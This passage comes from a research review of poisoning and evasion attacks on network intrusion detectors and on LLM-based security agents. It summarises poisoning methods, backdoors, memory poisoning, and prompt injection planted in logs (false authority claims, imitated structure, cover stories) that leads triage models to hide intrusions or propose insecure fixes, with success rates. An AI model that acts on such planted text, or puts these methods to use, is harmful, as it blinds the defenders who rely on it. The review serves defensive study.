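1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Three hundred repetitions of one attack would not be independent, so the team would need many different attacks and preferably several networks.

If the calculated changes worked no better than random ones, elShehaby and Matrawy would be right that gradient attacks are not a practical concern for network detectors. If different commands worked well even against the retrained copy, designers would have to plan for evasion from the start, mostly by testing many ordinary variations of each attack. There would be a strong case for defending specifically against gradient methods only if the substitute model gave attackers a clear advantage that justified the extra hours.

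## Can attackers poison what detectors learn from?

Daily retraining makes an attacker's knowledge of a detector outdated, but it also gives outsiders regular chances to influence what the detector learns by sending traffic. Much of the traffic on a public web server comes from strangers, and there is too much of it to check by hand.

*A Comprehensive Review* (2026), a survey of attacks on network detectors, separates adding new training data from altering existing data or the model itself. An ordinary outsider can only add data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers usually cannot get into a training database, but they can send samples to honeypots, the decoy machines that some teams use to collect malware for training.

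Poisoning takes longer than evasion, and the attacker normally cannot choose the labels, but attackers may still consider it when evasion is hard. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, who studied detectors for industrial equipment, argue that it is difficult to cause much physical damage while evading a neural-network detector, so an attacker might try to poison it first.

### The first experiments

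In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) attacked Polygraph, a system that automatically wrote signatures for computer worms by finding strings that samples of suspicious traffic had in common. Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the samples were unrelated to the worm, but they had tested it with accidental noise. Perdisci and colleagues simulated a worm that sent one or two harmless flows with each copy of itself. They designed these flows so that Polygraph would collect them as suspicious too and be misled by them.

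Polygraph could produce three types of signature, and a defender needs only one that works. With one fake flow per copy, which made half the samples noise, all three types failed together in 44% of runs in one set of tests and 20% in another. With two fake flows per copy, those figures rose to 62% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues wrote that 50% noise could prevent useful signatures "a majority of the times", which is true of most of the signature types individually but not of all three together.

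In one severe failure, a signature set to catch every copy of the worm also flagged 11.7% of innocent web requests, and any stricter setting missed every copy. The researchers tested their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public, so the exact rates may not match the original's. They argue that a system can tolerate a lot of random error in its training data and still be vulnerable to a smaller amount of deliberate error.

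Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for a whole backbone network, the high-capacity links that join many smaller networks. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and it raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic did not fit them. The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over one site on the backbone and wanted to hide a later denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. During the training week, the attacker added irregular traffic along the route the later attack would take, so that large swings there came to look normal.

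The test used measurements from Abilene, a research network with 12 sites, taken every five minutes on 54 links. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. An attacker who instead increased the traffic by about 5% a week for three weeks, while the detector kept retraining, had a 50% chance of evading it. Axelsson had warned about this kind of gradual teaching in 2000.

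Making the detector track more patterns did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaced PCA with a method that is less sensitive to extreme measurements. The new detector resisted the poisoning and, when poisoned, raised fewer false alarms than the original. So a better learning method can remove much of the problem without anyone identifying the poisoned data. However, this defence was designed for one kind of detector, and the attack it counters requires control of a backbone site, which very few attackers have.

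### How much poison does it take?

The question has an exact answer for one simple kind of detector, the centroid detector. It represents each piece of activity as a point and averages all its training points to find a centre. It accepts anything within a fixed radius of that centre and flags the rest. PAYL, the byte-counting detector discussed earlier, is one example. To get a particular attack outside the radius accepted, the attacker sends harmless-looking activity that gradually moves the centre towards that attack.

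Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and keeps all its past data. It learns only from points it accepts, so a poisoned point can lie at most one radius from the current centre. The k-th poisoned point is one of n + k points in the average, and can therefore move the centre by at most 1/(n + k) radii. Adding up these steps for i poisoned points gives a limit on the total shift D:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

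Nelson and Joseph first showed this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, gave another proof. Turned round, it gives the number of poisoned points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

With n = 1,000, a shift of one radius takes about 1,718 points. The number grows exponentially with the distance, which sounds reassuring.

However, the result depends on the detector never forgetting anything. Each new point then counts for less than the one before, and the detector becomes slow to adapt when the network really changes. Most teams would want it to drop old data. If it keeps a fixed window of n points, a poisoned point always moves the centre by 1/n radii, however long the attack has been going on, and the shift becomes

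D = i/n

| Shift needed, in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping whichever old point was closest to the new one, to keep the data varied. The shift still grew linearly.

The first row of the table matters most in practice. Kloft and Laskov compared 20 real web attacks with normal requests to a research institute's server, and the shifts needed ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 radii. At that distance, perfect memory makes very little difference. The exponential protection applies only to attacks that look nothing like normal traffic, and all 20 of these attacks resembled it.

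The better protection comes from other people's traffic. So far the attacker has supplied every new point, but on a real network normal requests keep arriving and pull the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, each of those pushes the centre forward by 1/n, while each normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the shift can never exceed

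ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, even over years. For the 20 attacks, the attacker needed to supply between 5% and 15% of the traffic. For one of them, the formula predicted a required share of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

On the example network with 1,000,000 events a day, 5% to 15% would be 50,000 to 150,000 events, while the stranger sent a few hundred requests. Kloft and Laskov think this could be a major obstacle on busy sites. I am more cautious about calling it prohibitive, since 150,000 requests a day is fewer than two a second.

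Keeping up that volume without anyone noticing is probably the harder part. On a small site with 2,000 requests a day, 100 to 300 would be enough.

The formulas assume that the attacker knows the detector and its training data exactly. Kloft and Laskov's longer analysis, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), examines the precaution of stopping learning when false alarms rise, because a centre that has moved towards an attack has also moved away from normal traffic. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples for three other methods. Nobody has an equally exact formula for a large neural network, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

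### Backdoors in network detectors

A backdoor can require far less poisoned data than moving an average, which takes a noticeable share of the data. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in detectors trained on recorded traffic, including traffic from a botnet (a group of infected computers under one attacker's control) on a university network. The attacker could add connections but could not remove any, change labels or tamper with the training software. The poisoned traffic was labelled benign, so the detector learned to associate a certain pattern of connections with benign activity.

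The researchers then added the pattern to malicious activity that a clean model had recognised. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, classified up to 70% of this activity as benign. At 1%, the best version of the attack reached 95%. Two less conspicuous versions of the pattern succeeded more than 80% of the time when at least 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The attack was generally less successful against a neural network.

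Performance on clean data hardly changed. The F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, started at 0.96 for the gradient boosting model and 0.93 for the neural network, and moved by less than 0.037 on average. A careful team might question a change of that size, or mistake it for ordinary variation between training runs.

0.1% is enough here, while a centroid detector takes 5% or more, probably because a centroid detector has only one centre and all the normal traffic helps to hold it in place. A flexible model can learn a separate rule for a rare pattern, and if the pattern almost never occurs in clean data, almost no clean examples contradict the rule.

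Severi and colleagues also found that using a substitute model to guess which features mattered worked at least as well, on average, as querying the detector. An attacker may therefore not need any feedback from the detector, which weakens one objection from the evasion debate. The attacker did need a sample of labelled traffic similar to the victim's, and in the experiments this came from the same recording as the test data. The features also summarise what each internal computer does over 30 seconds, so the attacker would probably need to control software on such a computer already. This makes the attack more useful to an intruder who wants to stay hidden than to a stranger on the internet.

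### Detectors trained by several organisations

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared detector without pooling their traffic. Each trains a model on its own data and sends only that model to a central server, which combines the models it receives. The server cannot inspect the data, so one dishonest or compromised member can contribute a poisoned model. Researchers typically assume that 5%, 10% or 20% of the members are compromised, according to *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024).

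Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, simulated three members training a shared intrusion detector. One member reversed some of its labels, marking attacks as benign and benign traffic as attacks. The detector pooled every member's decision trees and took a majority vote.

| Labels reversed by the attacker | Accuracy of the attacker's own model | Accuracy of the shared detector |
|---|---|---|
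| None | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

In the single simulation that Muallem and colleagues ran, the shared detector barely changed even though the attacker held a third of the votes. This result was close to guaranteed, because the other 200 trees will always outvote the attacker's 100 when they agree. The researchers expect worse results from the more common approach of averaging the members' models, which they have not yet tested.

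They also suggest that the server could catch the attacker by testing each member's model separately, since the attacker's accuracy fell so far. This would work against a clumsy attacker, but an accuracy check would probably miss a backdoor, as *CARVY-FL* (2026) notes for federated learning in general. The experiment did not include a backdoor. FSC (2020) considered backdoors, and mainly defences against them, in a related detector that learns across many machines which programs normally start.

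### The retraining trade-off

In elShehaby and Matrawy's test, retraining the model once undid most of the damage from attacks built with its old gradients, but none of the new training data was poisoned. Rubinstein and colleagues' three-week attack worked because the detector was repeatedly retrained. Frequent retraining therefore hinders attackers who have studied the model, but it helps those who can add to its training data.

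It is useful to separate how often a team retrains from how much old data it keeps. In Kloft and Laskov's model, the largest shift an attacker can achieve depends only on their share of the traffic. The size of the window determines how quickly they get there. A short window therefore lets poison in faster, but it also clears it out faster. Once the attacker stops, a detector with a window of 1,000 points loses half of the shift after about 693 normal points:

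(1 − 1/1,000)^693 ≈ 0.5

A detector that kept every point, and had added 1,718 poisoned points to its first 1,000, would need another 2,718 normal points to halve the shift. Both figures assume that the detector still accepts normal traffic after the shift, which may not be true if the shift is large.

*FL-CLEANER* (2025) notes that later rounds of federated training can easily overwrite a backdoor if the attacker controls only a few members with unrepresentative data. An attacker who needs the backdoor to last would have to keep contributing, which would give defenders more chances to notice.

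elShehaby and Matrawy's detectors retrained daily on a sample from all earlier days, which seems a sensible compromise. The model changes often, but one day's traffic makes up a shrinking part of the data. The cost is slower adaptation, and a backdoor that needs only 0.1% of the data could still get in. For a team worried about poisoning, checking where new data came from before using it is probably more valuable than finding the ideal schedule.

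### Poisoning an agent's memory

Language-model agents usually do not retrain on a company's alerts, but many keep notes from past cases and look them up later. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of attack, describes the process in two steps. After session t, the agent updates its memory M using the record of the session, τ. Before each session, it retrieves some context c that seems relevant to the new request, x:

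M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

U is whatever method the agent uses to write to its memory, and ρ is its method of retrieval. If an outsider's text appears in the record of one session, U may save the text or a summary of it, and ρ may retrieve it in another. The text could then affect how a triage agent handles a different alert weeks later, when the original log record is no longer in view, whereas text planted in logs for immediate effect is meant to work while the agent is reading that record.

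Researchers have measured very little of this in SOC agents. The closest experiments, all from 2026, concern general assistants and the safety systems that guard other models. Even there, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker could write to the memory directly or log in as the user, and reports little work on poison that arrives through an agent's tools. SOC agents use such tools to search logs.

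*Membrane* (2026) presents a safety filter that learns from feedback and stores what it learns. After 80 clean examples, an attacker who controlled the feedback poisoned 10% or 20% of the examples that followed. At 20%, the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, and the share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The filter retrieved the poisoned entries only 2.3% to 7.5% of the time, and a second check removed a third or more of those.

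This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own system, and a SOC agent might retrieve poisoned entries more often. Security alerts are repetitive, so the agent may retrieve a false note about a common type of alert every time that alert appears.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a different failure, in a defence that writes its own rules after observing an attack. The attacker carries out a real attack without touching the defence's memory directly, and the defence stores a rule that blocks the attack but also keeps blocking legitimate work. An agent that wrote its own firewall rules could presumably fail in the same way. This would be a lasting version of the forged attacks that Ptacek and Newsham described in 1998.

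Analyst feedback could also spread errors. If an agent treats closed cases as precedents, one wrongly closed alert may lead it to close others like it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this in a working SOC. More general studies suggest that it will be hard to prevent by design. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving a lot makes memory useful on long tasks but also easier to poison. Existing defences against prompt injection covered only part of the problem.

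### Access and field evidence

The attacks differ most in the access they need.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading a signature generator (Perdisci and colleagues) | Traffic that the system collects as suspicious | An outsider who knows how the generator works |
| Hiding a flood on a backbone (Rubinstein and colleagues) | One site on the backbone | A very capable intruder or an insider |
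| Shifting a centroid detector (Kloft and Laskov) | 5% to 15% of new traffic | An outsider, most easily on a quiet server |
| Planting a backdoor (Severi and colleagues) | 0.1% to 1% of training data, labelled benign | Probably an intruder already inside |
| Reversing labels in joint training (Muallem and colleagues) | One of three members | A compromised or dishonest member |
| Poisoning a filter's feedback (*Membrane*) | 10% to 20% of the feedback after a clean start | Someone whose reports the system trusts |

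All of these results come from recorded or simulated data. The biggest unknown is how much of a real training set one outsider can supply. Security teams could estimate this without staging an attack by recording, at each retraining, what share of the data came from each outside source and how much of it had been checked. If the largest source supplied 0.01%, a lone outsider could not carry out most of the attacks in the table. But an attacker can use many addresses, so a low figure would not be conclusive.

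A company could go further with a live test by training a second copy of its detector and hiring a team to poison it from outside. It would keep that team's traffic out of the training data for the detector it relies on. After a few months, it would run the same attacks against both copies and count those that only the poisoned one missed, which would measure the harm directly. The company would also learn whether its analysts had noticed anything.

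Evidence of real poisoning is harder to get, because a poisoned detector and an ordinary bad one can miss the same intrusion. To tell the two apart, teams would need to keep their old training data and models. After a missed intrusion, investigators could remove the intruder's earlier traffic, retrain the detector, and check whether it now detects the intrusion. For an agent, they would need a record of where each memory came from and which verdicts relied on it.

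## How often does text planted in logs mislead a language model's analysis?

Text planted in a log can take effect the first time a language model reads it, so researchers can test it more easily than the slow poisoning of a detector or an agent's memory. Systems that only label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response are the simplest to test. An attacker cannot use such a system to run commands, but analysts who trust a wrong label or summary may fail to investigate an intrusion.

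### One model under 48 conditions

The most detailed results come from *Poisoning the Watchtower*, which Pandey and Bhujang published in May 2026. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on log entries that a program generated from templates. Each condition used 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to send commands to a database. The researchers planted text in one field of each malicious entry, chosen at random from the fields an outsider can write to, and left the 80 benign entries unchanged.

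They tried four kinds of text:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, as if someone senior had already cleared the entry
- an imitation of trusted structure, formatted to look as if the log had ended and an official verdict followed
- an order disguised as encoded data

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Combining these three tasks with four kinds of text and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions. An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign, and an attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model proposed no action or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the malicious activity, or concluded that the activity was harmless despite contrary evidence in the log. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4o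 mini succeeded without defences.

| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Disguised order | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct orders never got a malicious entry labelled benign, with or without defences, probably because developers have trained models to resist this well-known trick. False claims of authority worked on 82 of the 120 entries. Pandey and Bhujang think the model still detected the attack in these cases but gave the evidence less weight.

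The disguised orders failed in every condition, which makes them an accidental control. Since GPT-4o mini handled all of those entries correctly, the planted text must have caused most of the failures in the other rows. But the perfect score also suggests that the attacks were easy to recognise. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed at least 40% of attack alerts when nobody was trying to fool them, and planted text might have more influence on a model that is already unsure.

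### Why summaries are more exposed than labels

Averaged over the four kinds of text, attacks succeeded on 38% of summaries and 21% of labels when no defense was used. A model writing a summary has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and Pandey and Bhujang argue that each decision gives planted text another way to affect the result. To assign a label, the model makes one choice from a short list, and an obvious sign of attack is often enough to determine that choice.

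With imitated structure, none of the undefended summaries contained an explicit benign label, but 96% left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Monitoring software that searched only for benign labels would have missed these failures.

Part of the gap between summaries and labels comes from the scoring. The two failure rates measure somewhat different things, because a summary could fail in three ways and a label in only one. If a summary had failed only when it explicitly called the attack benign, summaries would have looked much safer than labels, with failure rates of 7% against 68% for false authority and 0% against 17% for imitated structure. The broader definition is still more useful, since a summary that omits the attack is harmful whatever words it uses.

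Without defences, false authority worked better on labels than on summaries. When the researchers restricted the model to fixed answers, so that it chose between prepared summaries, attacks succeeded on average 16% of the time on summaries and 12% on labels. Choosing a prepared summary is close to choosing a label, so most of the extra exposure of summaries seems to come from letting the model write freely.

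### How much the defences helped

The first defence put each field inside tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them. The third kept the tags and the warning, dropped the filter, and forced the model's output into a short list of labels or prewritten sentences. These are the average success rates against GPT-4o mini over all four kinds of text:

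| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Tags and warning | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Tags, warning and filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags, warning and fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The strongest defence cut the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which a sensible attacker would not use. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the rate fell from 50.5% to 23.5%. If the attacker used whichever text worked best for each task, it fell from 68% to 30%. The defence cut the rate by slightly more than half in all three calculations, but 30% is probably closest to what a defender should plan for.

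Adding a defence sometimes made the attack more successful. False authority succeeded on 15% of labels when the model had only the tags and the warning, and on 33% when it also had to choose its answer from a short list. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the choices makes it easier for a supposed authority to push the model towards "benign". They put the margin of error at 7 to 9 percentage points for most rates, so the increase to 33% is probably real. The rise from 15% to 22% with the filter could be due to chance.

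The result tables do not include false alarms on the benign entries. A defence could lower attack success just by making the model flag more entries overall, which would send more benign ones to analysts.

### The simulated analyst

Pandey and Bhujang used the simulated analyst to test their software without paying for a real model. They set its success rates to match older research. A code computed from the entry's identifier and the test condition determined each outcome, so the simulated analyst never interpreted the planted text.

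This explains why the predictions for direct orders, which had worked well on older models, were so wrong. For imitated structure in undefended summaries, the predicted success rate was 95% and the actual rate was 96%, but the predictions underestimated how often that attack would still work once there were defences.

Across all conditions, the correlation between the simulator's predicted success rates and the real ones was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. On all three tasks, the simulator was less accurate than simply predicting that every attack would fail. Its average errors were 30, 27 and 22 percentage points, compared with 13, 26 and 13 for that prediction. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that simulations like this can suggest hypotheses but are not evidence about real models.

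### A second study with much higher rates

Karanjai and colleagues reported far higher attack success rates in July 2026. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain planted text. They tested three production models, which their abstract does not name. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. When the researchers split the text across several entries to get past filters that check entries one at a time, the success rate was 76.4%.

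They then combined input filtering, stronger instructions and checks on the model's output. They report that this reduced attacks by 90.4% and left 8.4% of attacks successful. The abstract does not state which starting rate the reduction refers to, but it can be worked out approximately:

8.4% / (1 − 0.904) = 87.5%

Allowing for rounding, the starting rate must have been between about 86.5% and 88.5%. The maximum of 88.2% falls in that range, but the average of 83.4% does not and would have given a reduction of 89.9%. So the 8.4% is probably the rate that remained in the most successful attack setting, and may not be the average for all three models.

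Some of the gap between 83.4% and 26.6% comes from averaging, so it doesn't show that one study's models were three times as easy to fool. Half of the text planted in Pandey and Bhujang's test hardly ever worked. The two kinds that did work succeeded 50.5% of the time without defences, and one reached 96% on summaries.

The studies also counted different outcomes as success for the planted text. Pandey and Bhujang counted only failures to report or respond to an attack, while Karanjai and colleagues also counted false alarms, extracted information and hijacked output. Some definitions would count it as a failure when a model copies a planted phrase into its answer, even if the model still warns the analyst about the intrusion. Manivannan and Alharthi argue that a good report should quote suspicious text, because leaving it out would suppress evidence.

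The studies also used different models and logs. Pandey and Bhujang's synthetic entries had none of the cut-off fields and odd formatting found in logs from working systems. They planted text in 60% of entries, compared with 20% in LogInject, and an outsider could usually plant text in a smaller share of a company's logs than either. Neither average reliably predicts how often attacks on a particular company's system would succeed.

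### The wording of the analyst's request

Tests on forensic tools, which investigators use to examine a computer after a suspected break-in, suggest that the request to the model can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at the Black Hat Asia conference, Nakajima (2026) connected language models to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines. The attacker already controlled a Windows computer and planted text in one of its scheduled tasks, which are programs set to run at certain times. The text imitated the boundaries of the data format that the tool uses for its results, in order to make the model report that it had found no threat.

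Nakajima asked each of four models to investigate in four ways and ran 50 trials of each combination. The table shows how often the planted text hid the threat.

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise verdict | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

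Qwen3-235B went from never being fooled to being fooled every time, with the same evidence and the same planted text. Nakajima describes the attack's success rate with a fixed format as about 0% for all models, but gpt-oss-120B was fooled in 6 of 50 trials. Even 0 successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

The fixed format may not fully explain the result. The request that used it also listed signs of malicious activity to look for, and its sample answer contained a verdict of "suspicious". A model that just copied that verdict would also have scored 0%, and the slides include no results for harmless machines that could rule this out. A fairer comparison would change only the format and include some harmless machines.

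These results seem to conflict with Pandey and Bhujang's finding that restricting the model to fixed answers made false claims of authority more effective at changing its labels. The difference may be because Nakajima's planted text was meant to produce a reassuring reply that did not fit the required format, whereas "benign" was a permitted answer in Pandey and Bhujang's test. If so, a fixed format would protect less against an attacker who asked for an answer that the format allows.

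Nakajima also found that limiting the agent's permissions could block attacks that use the tool to run commands, but not attacks that hide evidence or cast suspicion on a harmless program.

### Whether the text reaches the model

In Pandey and Bhujang's test, the planted text always reached the model. On a working system, the text first has to survive storage in the SIEM, and software then has to retrieve it. If s is the chance that the text survives, r the chance that software retrieves it after that, and m the chance that it then misleads the model, the overall success rate is

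s × r × m

If the text survives 80% of the time and the software retrieves it half the time, an attack that fools the model in 33% of cases would succeed about 13% of the time overall.

Seymour's study of a production SIEM examines these stages, separates realistic effects from theoretical ones, and checks which defences only appear to work. Its abstract gives no success rates.

In the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, the attack caused no breaches when the software did not retrieve the planted log. This happened with a single planted entry among 100 logs and with a disguised entry among 50. Getting planted text retrieved is probably easier in alert triage than when an analyst asks a general question, because a triage agent usually starts with the records behind the alert. An attacker who plants text in the request that causes the alert can expect the model to see it.

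The security company LevelBlue demonstrated an attack using text planted in Windows event logs that a commercial Microsoft service summarised. Microsoft decided the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The demonstration proves that the attack is possible, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it works.

### Newer models

GPT-4o mini was almost two years old when Pandey and Bhujang published their results, and the models in Nakajima's tests are not current either. Few tests with logs have used models from the second half of 2026. The most useful is in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which tested Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in November 2026. The alerts came from a simulated company with 200 employees, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The models received each alert with up to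 25 log events and instructions to treat every field as untrusted.

Fixed instructions planted in the logs had almost no effect. Flash-Lite closed one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. Canale then had another language model write text for each attack, check whether the triage model had closed the case, and try again. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance. Because they contained no instructions, telling the triage model to treat the fields as data did not help.

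| Triage model | Cases closed without planted text | Other cases closed after one attempt | Other cases closed after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% (up to eight attempts) |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% (up to four attempts) |

Both models wrongly closed some cases even without planted text, and these totals include those errors. Gemini 4 missed 14% of the attacks without planted text and about 29% with it. Flash-Lite missed 41% without it, about 54% after one attempt to mislead it, and 74% after eight. Flash-Lite's ordinary mistakes therefore caused more missed attacks than the first attempt added.

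The figures for Gemini 4 are uncertain, because 17% is only 4 of the 24 remaining cases and the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 37%. The test might also have been too easy, because the attacker was a small model on a limited budget. However, the attacker saw every verdict, which an outsider normally cannot. The results after one attempt are therefore a better guide to an outsider's attack, though an outsider could practise on a public model first.

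An attack can cause several alerts, so analysts may still see it when the model closes one of them. Canale also tested a fuller system in which fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The attacker tried to get Gemini 4 to close one alert from each of seven attacks and succeeded twice. In both cases, another alert from the same attack still reached an analyst. Success rates for single log entries can therefore overstate how often planted text hides an entire intrusion from analysts.

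Studies of attacks outside security logs also find that commands work less well than plausible content. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that forceful commands largely failed against GPT-5, which often carried on with its task or asked for more details. One alternative to such commands was text that looked like a normal part of the document. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found that planting false content was the most successful kind of attack in each of six industrial tasks.

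Planted text can still fool newer models about who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tested such attacks in October in a simple tool-use exercise. They succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, in 98.8% of trials against Claude Sonnet 5, in 98.5% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates do not apply to triage, because following a planted request is different from misjudging a security alert. They do suggest that a model's resistance to plain orders is a poor predictor of its resistance to text that imitates a trusted source.

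### Whether an analyst would notice

A wrong summary does less harm if the analyst reading it checks the log. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports some encouraging results from a working SOC that used an AI assistant to draft its ticket analysis. In all seven tickets where the draft and the analyst's verdict were directly opposed, the assistant classified the activity as malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. On another ticket, the assistant named a suspicious web address that did not appear in the alert or in any search result, and somebody caught the error.

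In one of the seven disagreements, a computer had contacted a harmless service that looks up internet addresses. The alert included a reference link about malware that uses such services, and the assistant apparently treated this background material as evidence. Nobody had planted the link, but attackers try to cause similar mistakes.

All seven disagreements were possible false alarms, which analysts have reason to check. An attacker would instead want a reassuring draft about a real intrusion, which a busy analyst has less reason to question. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that relying too much on language models was a central concern among the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed. Neither study measured how often analysts accept a summary that an attacker has distorted.

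### What a decisive test would need

A better test would start with real logs from a working SIEM, including the fields that its software shortens or rewrites. Tsegai and colleagues have shown that researchers can replay recorded telemetry through a live SIEM. Hired attackers would send their text from outside, and the normal software would determine what is stored and retrieved. Testers would run each alert with and without the planted text, so that they did not blame attackers for the model's ordinary mistakes.

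The test should cover several current models and at least two kinds of attacker. One would practise on public models and get a single attempt at the real system. The other would see the system's verdicts and keep revising the text, which would give an estimate of the worst case. Manivannan and Alharthi propose recording separately whether the planted text appears in the report, whether the model acts on it, and whether it causes an unintended tool call. A model that warned an analyst about the text would then not count as fooled.

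Human analysts would then review the cases. Some would receive an accurate summary, some a distorted one, and some only the logs. The main result would be the share of real attacks that they closed. If distorted summaries raised that share from 10% to 20%, the researchers would need about 200 attack cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because decisions by the same analyst are not independent. The analysts should also see plenty of harmless alerts and work at their normal pace, since people who know that every case is an attack will read the logs more carefully than usual.

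## What can planted text make an agent do?

A distorted summary does harm only if somebody acts on it. Some agents skip that step and propose or carry out repairs to a running system themselves. Researchers have tested such agents with planted text, mostly in IT operations and cloud debugging rather than in SOCs. Depending on the test, the agents did what the attacker wanted in anywhere from 0% to more than 90% of attempts.

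### Tampering with defenders before language models

Some earlier automated defenders used reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulated network, receives a reward or penalty for each result, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If o is what the defender observes and π is its policy, it takes the action

a = π(o)

An attacker who replaces the defending agent's observation o with a false one, o′, can make it take the action π(o′) without changing its policy π. The agent might then isolate a healthy server or leave an infected one alone.

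Pasquini and colleagues describe two studies of this kind, both of which assumed an attacker already inside the system. In 2021, Molina-Markham and colleagues showed that tampering with telemetry could mislead a network defender trained by reinforcement learning. Their attacker had high privileges, for example through remote-control software on the target. In 2025, Burbano and colleagues studied how an attacker could steer such a defender's actions. Their attacker had taken over part of the system and could alter or invent logs and alerts at will.

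Someone with that much access can often do harm directly, so misleading the defender may add little. The threat is more serious if an outsider can mislead the defender.

### A false diagnosis from outside

Pasquini and colleagues gave their attacker access only to the public interfaces of three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. They tested two agent designs on each application. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Flash adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. Both could read telemetry, issue commands and submit a solution. Each design ran on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

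The attacker had one of three goals: to make the agent add an untrusted source of software, downgrade a service to a version with known security flaws, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the resulting 36 combinations five times on a freshly installed system, for 180 trials in all.

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel site 82% |
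| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Goal | Old version 93%, software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

Pasquini and colleagues report an overall success rate of 90%, but they count 20 failed runs in their failure analysis, which implies 89%. The difference comes from the hotel site, where their 82% success rate implies 11 failures but they count 13.

An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the fix the attacker wanted. The researchers did not go on to break into the weakened system. They used another model, o4-mini, to judge whether the proposed fix matched the attacker's. They checked 20 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%. They expect mistakes to be rare because the comparison is simple.

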